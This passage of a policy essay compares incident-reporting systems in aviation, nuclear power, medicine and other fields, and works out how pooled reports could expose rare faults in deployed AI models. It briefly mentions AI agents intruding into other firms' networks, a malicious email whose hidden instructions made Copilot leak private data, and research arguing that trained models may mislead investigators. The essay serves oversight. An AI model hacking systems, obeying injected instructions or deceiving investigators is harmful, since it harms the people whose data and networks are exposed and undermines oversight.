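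Justin Philip Flores, a reader of Accascina's article, doubted that lawmakers would grant AI companies immunity after the intrusions of 2026. He also noted that air traffic controllers can see an aircraft stray off course without a report from the pilot, while the public learned of the AI intrusions only when the companies chose to disclose them. His objection is strong against a general immunity, but the protection for pilots and mechanics who report to ASRS is much narrower. A similar rule for AI could protect companies that quickly report near misses and faults that have done no serious harm, and leave them fully liable for everything else.

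Protecting people who find faults in other companies' systems is easier to justify, because they did not create the danger. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) offers legal wording that developers could adopt to protect good-faith researchers, and calls for a central organisation to coordinate their reports. Regulators would then no longer depend entirely on the developer, which would partly answer Flores's point about visibility. Fernández Ashman and colleagues similarly argue for confidential channels for whistleblowers and outside researchers, which they found missing from the draft EU guidance.

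Who holds the reports also affects what companies will put in them. Unlike NASA, the AI Office both receives reports on general-purpose models and enforces the rules against their providers, so a company has reason to report what the law requires and little more. In California, one office receives the reports and the attorney general brings any case. SAFE would admit governments only as observers, to keep them from controlling it. Its draft calls for independent governance, but Accascina worries that the founding companies will have settled the categories and working habits before anyone else joins. He would have bodies such as the OECD help design the categories and distribute the lessons, without access to the confidential reports.

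The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) against sharing schemes that inadvertently trigger a legal duty to report. SAFE and the EU Code could interact this way. Suppose a company that belongs to both learns on a Friday that its agent has broken into another firm's network. Under the Code, it would have five days to report to the AI Office, until Wednesday. Its confidential report to SAFE would be due on Thursday. If it told only SAFE, that report would be a record that it knew about the breach and missed the Code's deadline, so a cautious lawyer might advise it not to join SAFE. The two schemes could avoid this by accepting the same first report, with SAFE receiving additional details in confidence.

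The Forum also warns against deadlines too short for thorough analysis. Both EU procedures largely meet this objection by allowing an incomplete first report. Investigators can then work out the cause over the following weeks. Other companies could check their own systems during that time if someone has told them what to look for.

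## What carries over to deployed AI systems

The reporting laws of the EU, California and New York would not cover an update that makes a chatbot slightly less accurate for millions of people. Nuclear plants and oil companies find minor faults in records of routine tests and repairs, so their methods may be better at finding this kind of fault. The next table compares their databases with others that collect reports from operators, manufacturers or the public.

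| Database | Who reports | What triggers a report | Protection or incentive | Exposure data | Codes for cause and detection | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS (aviation) | Pilots, mechanics and other staff | Reporter's own judgement | Name removed; limited immunity | None | Both, in fully coded reports | FAA and manufacturers, after alerts from NASA |
| Licensee Event Reports (US nuclear plants) | Plant operators | Events listed in the rules | Legal duty | Reactor-years | Both, if analysts code the reports later | NRC and operators |
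| ICDE (redundant nuclear equipment) | Member countries | Shared cause impairs two or more components | Members must submit records to see others' | Group-years | Both, plus coupling factor | Regulators and operators in member countries |
| OREDA (oil and gas equipment) | Oil companies | Equipment failure, including a failed test | Access to the full database | Component-hours | Failure mode and detection, often incomplete at source | Companies that design and test the equipment |
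| MAUDE (medical devices) | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals; others if they wish | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | Legal duty for most | None | Device problem and effect on patient | Manufacturers and FDA |
| Early warning reports (cars) | Carmakers | Quarterly totals; every claim of death or injury | Legal duty | Vehicles produced | Vehicle system only | NHTSA and carmakers |
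| AI Incident Database | Anyone | Alleged harm or near harm, usually in the news | No formal protection | None | Harm or technical cause, for some records | Developers who choose to read it |

ICDE and OREDA are the best designed for finding latent failures. Both accept reports of faults that hurt nobody, record how each fault was found, and measure exposure. ASRS has no exposure data, but its analysts can call a mechanic and learn how a mistake happened. In all three, people who understand the equipment read the reports, and the findings reach others who can check their own equipment.

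Legal duties to report make less difference than one might expect. Carmakers and device manufacturers must report by law, yet NHTSA missed the ignition switch fault for years, and MAUDE had no reports on most of the AI devices that companies recalled. Even a required report is of little use if the form has no field for the fact needed to identify the fault, such as the position of the ignition key.

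None of the databases combines immunity for individual reporters with exposure data. An AI pool would need both, because engineers know about faults that their employers may not want to disclose, and only the companies know how many requests their systems handle.

### Lessons from other industries

Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, looked for lessons in nine US industries: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and health care. They chose industries with well-established incident reporting. From the literature on those industries and on AI governance, they identified seven features that distinguish one reporting system from another:

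- whether its purpose is learning or holding someone accountable
- who sends and who receives the reports
- whether it covers safety, security or violations of rights
- how far the danger has developed, from a hazard to actual harm
- whether reporting is voluntary or mandatory
- whether reporters are anonymous, confidential or named
- what the recipient does with a report

They then selected reporting systems from the nine industries and classified them by these features. A latent failure corresponds to what they call a hazard, a condition in the system that could cause an incident under circumstances that have not yet occurred.

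A single reporting system can rarely serve both learning and accountability, because fear of punishment discourages people from reporting incidents. A government that wants both may need two systems. Agencies without regulatory powers, such as NASA, usually run the systems meant for learning.

Wei and Heim also recommend collecting near misses. They cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm. A system that accepted only reports of major harm would have excluded more than 99% of those incidents.

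Mandatory reporting can work if the law carefully defines which incidents must be reported. One study found that requiring companies to report data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by about 10%. But some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches where the thief had also taken the encryption key. An AI law that exempted "test environments" could create a similar loophole for intrusions like those of 2026.

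Copying ASRS does not guarantee success. The US railway regulator set up a similar confidential system, C3RS, and had NASA run it too, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought it ineffective. AI developers compete closely and have been reluctant to share technical details, so they may be no keener to take part than the railways were. The aviation authorities involved the industry early in the design of ASRS, which Wei and Heim consider one reason for its success.

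The study is more useful as a guide to designing reporting systems than as evidence that reporting works, because Wei and Heim deliberately chose industries with strong reporting systems and did not compare them with industries that had none. They also did not weigh the benefits of reporting against its costs.

In a European Commission poll cited in a longer version of the paper (Wei and Heim, 2025), 81% of consumers who had a problem with a product told the retailer or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer, and 10% told a government agency. If AI users behave similarly, deployers will receive most of the complaints, and a pool that collects only from model developers will miss many of them.

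### The case for adverse event reporting

Gailmard and colleagues propose a reporting system for AI like the one medicine uses for adverse events, which are harms that follow the use of a drug or device. They propose it because US regulators face four obstacles: the risks are uncertain, developers know far more than regulators do, politicians disagree about how strict to be, and agencies have small budgets. Reports from real use would reduce the uncertainty and the gap in knowledge, and would give politicians evidence to debate. The system would also cost less at first than licensing or audits.

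The proposal draws on 21 studies of reporting systems and a comparison of 11 such systems in health, transport and digital security. Developers would have to report a narrow set of severe events. Users and other companies could report less serious ones voluntarily, with some protection from liability. Regulators would revise the criteria as they learned more, and researchers would have access to anonymised data.

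Starting with a narrow reporting duty would keep the first reports manageable, but reporting most latent failures would be voluntary. Voluntary reporting would therefore need better incentives than mandatory reporting. Gailmard and colleagues suggest offering reporting companies access to pooled industry data or technical help, much as ICDE rewards countries that submit records.

They would also use existing channels where possible, sending medical AI failures to the FDA and aviation failures to ASRS. This makes sense for investigating a scanner or an autopilot, but it would scatter reports of a fault in a general-purpose model. If the same model is used in a medical device, a car and a bank's chatbot, three agencies might each receive one puzzling report of the same fault. Gailmard and colleagues recommend cross-referencing between agencies, which would work only if every report named the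 underlying model.

A pooled incident database would be limited by missing exposure data, meaning records of how much each system is used. An AI provider can usually count the requests it handles, so the obstacle is persuading it to share the number.

### A record for AI faults

In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, Dixon and Frase (2024) found that voluntary reporting in US health care had missed incidents and produced data that analysts could not compare. They proposed a standard set of information for every report, with extra fields for particular industries. To help find latent failures, that set needs to include more than a description of the harm.

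Suppose 50 online shops have customer-service assistants that use the same model. On 3 March the provider updates the model. From then on, in one of every 20,000 answers about returns, an assistant counts the deadline from the order date instead of the delivery date. A customer who is wrongly led to think the deadline has passed may simply keep the goods. One shop's record of the fault could look like this.

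| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Introduced | 3 March, known from the provider's change log |
| First effect | 19 March or earlier; surviving logs begin on 15 March |
| Discovered | 14 April |
| Reported | 15 April |
| Model and system version | Model build of 3 March; shop's assistant version 7.0 |
| Base model | Model M, which the other 49 shops also use |
| Configuration | System prompt 12; order lookup tool 2.3; default randomness setting |
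| Task | Give the deadline for returning an item |
| Failure mode | Deadline too early, counted from the wrong date |
| Way of detection | Customer complaint, then a check of logged requests across the pool |
| Affected requests | 3 of 60,000 checked; about 600,000 answered in the pool since the update |
| Evidence kept | Redacted conversations, order records, tool responses |

Each date entry records how well the shop knows the date. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the European Commission's reporting template distinguishes the start, end and detection of an incident but does not define them. The "end" could mean the day the provider fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. As a simple improvement, they suggest having reporters mark each date as known, estimated or unknown.

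The version field should identify the exact build, because a provider can change a model without changing its name, just as General Motors changed its ignition switch without changing the part number. Software can fill in the version and configuration fields automatically, which leaves staff more time to describe what went wrong.

The pool should also accept three kinds of routine event that companies may not regard as incidents:

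- **Rollbacks**, in which a company restores an earlier version. The record should give both versions and the reason, even if the reason is only a suspicion.
- **Failed regression tests.** These tests check whether an update has broken something that used to work. A failure before release is a near miss, and other companies that use the same model may not have the test that caught it. Companies should also report how many tests they ran, so that analysts can calculate a failure rate.
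- **User complaints**, including those that staff resolved with an apology or refund. Staff should code what the user saw and leave the cause open until somebody has investigated.

Rolling back an AI system can hide a fault as effectively as the Post Office's account corrections did, because the company solves its own problem and nobody tells other companies about it. Most rollback records in a pooled database would need no investigation, just as most minor events at a nuclear plant need none.

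### What investigators need to find the cause

The record describes what the assistant did, but a provider also needs to know why. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into three groups. System factors are part of the agent's design and development, such as its training data, its system prompt (standing instructions) and its scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its tools). Contextual factors arise in a particular use, such as an ambiguous request, a broken tool or a misleading web page. Cognitive errors are visible faults in how the agent handled the task, such as overlooking or misunderstanding information, choosing a bad plan or carrying out a good plan badly.

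The wrong return deadline could have come from any of these groups. The update may have included training examples that counted from the order date (a system factor). The shop's lookup tool may have limited the number of requests and returned no delivery date at busy times (a contextual factor). Or the assistant may have had both dates and used the wrong one (a cognitive error). The customer would see the same answer in all three cases, but the provider would need to change the training in the first, and the shop would need to repair its tool in the second.

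The tool's response would show whether the delivery date was available. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend logging every component's inputs and outputs, along with the model's written reasoning. An incident report would normally include only a redacted version of these logs, along with the exact model and system version, the settings, and the name and version of each tool. Developers would keep the full logs and a history of changes in case investigators asked for them.

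"Incident Analysis for AI Agents" applies its framework to the flaw that let a malicious email extract private data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. Public information was enough to identify weak filtering and the malicious email as contributing factors, but it did not show whether Copilot had mistaken the email's hidden instructions for a legitimate request or had identified them as malicious and followed them anyway.

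The three groups overlap. For example, a badly chosen training goal can count as a system factor or a contextual one. Ezell and colleagues accept this because they want to suggest repairs. The overlap would be a bigger problem in a pooled database, where analysts might count the same cause under different codes. Allowing several causes per record, as the IAEA does, would help, and the database's operators should regularly check whether two coders agree.

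### One bad answer in 20,000

Each of the 50 shops answers 2,000 questions a week about return deadlines, so it gives an average of 2,000 / 20,000 = 0.1 bad answers a week. Suppose customers notice and report a tenth of these bad answers.

| | One shop | Pool of 50 shops |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about return deadlines per week | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Bad answers expected per week | 0.1 | 5 |
| Average time between reports | 100 weeks | 2 weeks |
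| Time to collect 60,000 requests | 30 weeks | About 4 days |

A single shop would wait almost two years on average for its first report and would probably treat it as an isolated mistake. The pool would receive an average of three reports in six weeks. There is a 94% chance (49/50 × 48/50) that the first three would come from three different shops, in which case no shop would have seen the fault twice.

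Three similar reports might still not stand out, because customers sometimes complain about correct deadlines too. If the shops together receive one such complaint a week, the three reports would raise the expected total over six weeks from six to nine. A count that averages six has a standard deviation of about 2.4 by chance alone, so the trend tests that nuclear plants use would probably miss the increase. An analyst who read the nine complaints and checked the order dates could separate the three real errors from the rest.

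Searching the logs is much faster. Someone can calculate the correct deadline from the order record and compare it with the assistant's answer. Among 60,000 requests the expected number of bad answers is three, so the probability of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)⁶⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1 − e⁻³ ≈ 95%

The pool handles that many requests in about four days. If it ran the check after every update, it could find the fault sooner than the first customer report arrives on average.

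This depends on the quality of the test. If the test detected only half of the bad answers, the pool would need to check 120,000 requests for the same 95% chance. False alarms also add work. A test that wrongly flagged one correct answer in 1,000 would produce about 60 false alarms among 60,000 requests, and someone would need a few hours to examine them all and find the three real errors. If it wrongly flagged one in 20, there would be about 3,000 false alarms, and the search would hardly be worth doing by hand.

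Adding known bad answers to a copy of the logs can show what share of errors the test misses. If the test caught all of 20 planted errors, its true detection rate would probably be at least 86%, since a test with a lower rate would catch all 20 less than 5% of the time. The planted errors need to resemble real ones, or the result will be too optimistic. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends a broader version of this check, in which a company introduces controlled faults into realistic work to see whether its staff and software detect and contain them.

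The sample should also include every shop. Suppose only the five shops with a certain version of the lookup tool have the fault, at ten times the rate. A sample of 1,200 requests from each of the 50 shops would still contain three bad answers on average, but a sample that took all 60,000 requests from the other 45 shops would contain none.

### How far the methods transfer

AI outputs vary between runs, so an investigator who repeats a request may get a correct answer and reject a valid complaint. For most faults, the investigator can solve this by repeating the request many times, which takes little effort. If a request fails in 5% of runs, 59 repeats give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure (0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.05). The investigator needs the same model version, settings and tools, and Ezell and colleagues propose secure access to these for serious incidents. Some faults would still be hard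 to reproduce, such as one in Claude in 2025 that depended partly on how many requests the server was processing together.

Models also change much faster than valves. A valve design can build up decades of records, but a provider may replace a model within weeks, and the exposure count then starts again. High traffic makes up for this on common tasks. If the 50 shops checked four weeks of answers, or 400,000 requests, and found no errors, the rule of three would exclude error rates above about one in 133,000. But if a task came up only 40 times in those four weeks, 40 correct answers would exclude only error rates above 3/40, or 7.5%, and the provider might replace the model before the shops could collect many more.

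Artificial test questions can add cases for rare tasks, but they may lack whatever causes the real failures. Knowledge of old faults carries over better, because the provider can turn each one into a regression test for later versions. *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (Turri, 2026) lists data updates, retraining and even responses to earlier incidents as points where things can go wrong. The provider should therefore run the tests after repairs as well as after planned updates.

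Pooling is more effective when many products share a base model. A fault that one shop finds in model M probably exists at the other 49. If the shops instead used ten different models, with five shops each, it would take six weeks to collect 60,000 requests for any one model. But the shared model is also what ICDE calls a coupling factor. A shop that keeps a second assistant as a backup gains little protection if both use model M.

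Sidhu and colleagues call it an open question whether harm from one model across many deployments should count as one incident or many. A pool's operators can avoid choosing by keeping one record for the fault and linking it to a separate record for each occurrence. The fault record would need a common identifier. Turri notes that cybersecurity already uses such identifiers for known vulnerabilities. She also suggests linking incident reports to public registries of AI systems. If those registries listed each system's base model, the pool's operators could look up which other deployers to warn.

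A fault in an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, has no complete remedy. In *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, Matias and Zhang (2026) point out that developers have difficulty observing incidents with these models, and argue that reporting should cover the whole supply chain. Reports from deployers would help the developer find a fault. But the developer cannot update other people's copies or count the requests those copies handle, and some operators will never see a warning about it.

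Privacy limits how far back a pool can search. In 2025, according to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they normally kept nothing. With 30 days of logs, one shop would have about 8,600 relevant requests and only a 35% chance that even one got a bad answer. Removing names from longer logs does not fully protect privacy, because attackers can still recover sensitive information, according to research cited by Sidhu and colleagues.

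Sharing totals instead of conversations solves much of the problem. Each shop could run the test on 1,200 of its own requests and send the pool two numbers, the requests checked and the errors found. The pool would have the same 95% chance of detecting the fault without reading any conversations. But this works only while the data exist. Fujitsu needed archived branch files to trace the Horizon fault. If nobody keeps an assistant's conversations, nobody can later establish when it first gave wrong answers or which customers received them.

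Finally, people can flood a pool with reports or invent them. Mengesha and colleagues argue that AI harms are so underreported that even a database with some overcounting probably gives a reasonable lower bound for most of them. That would no longer hold if a competitor or an angry user used software to generate thousands of complaints. Fifty false reports a week would hide the one genuine report every two weeks in the example.

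The pool's operators could ask for evidence that a request took place. Ezell and colleagues note that users who report a problem to OpenAI can include a conversation ID, which the company can use to find the relevant logs. The operators could count each ID once, however many reports mention it, and give less weight to reports without one. Someone outside the company should be able to check that a report matches the logs, because otherwise a provider could dismiss genuine complaints as false. Users whose conversations aren't stored would have no such evidence, so the operators should still read their reports but leave them out of the pool's rates.

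Misleading evidence from the AI itself is harder to guard against. Matias and Zhang argue that reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding certain results, gives models an incentive to mislead testers and investigators, and that researchers have no reliable way to minimise this. A model's written reasoning also does not always reflect how it reached an answer. Investigators can rely on other records where these exist, such as the shop's delivery records, which show the correct deadline whatever the assistant wrote about its reasoning. No such record exists for an assistant's advice on whether to leave a job, so a pool could collect millions of those answers with no reliable way to identify the bad ones.
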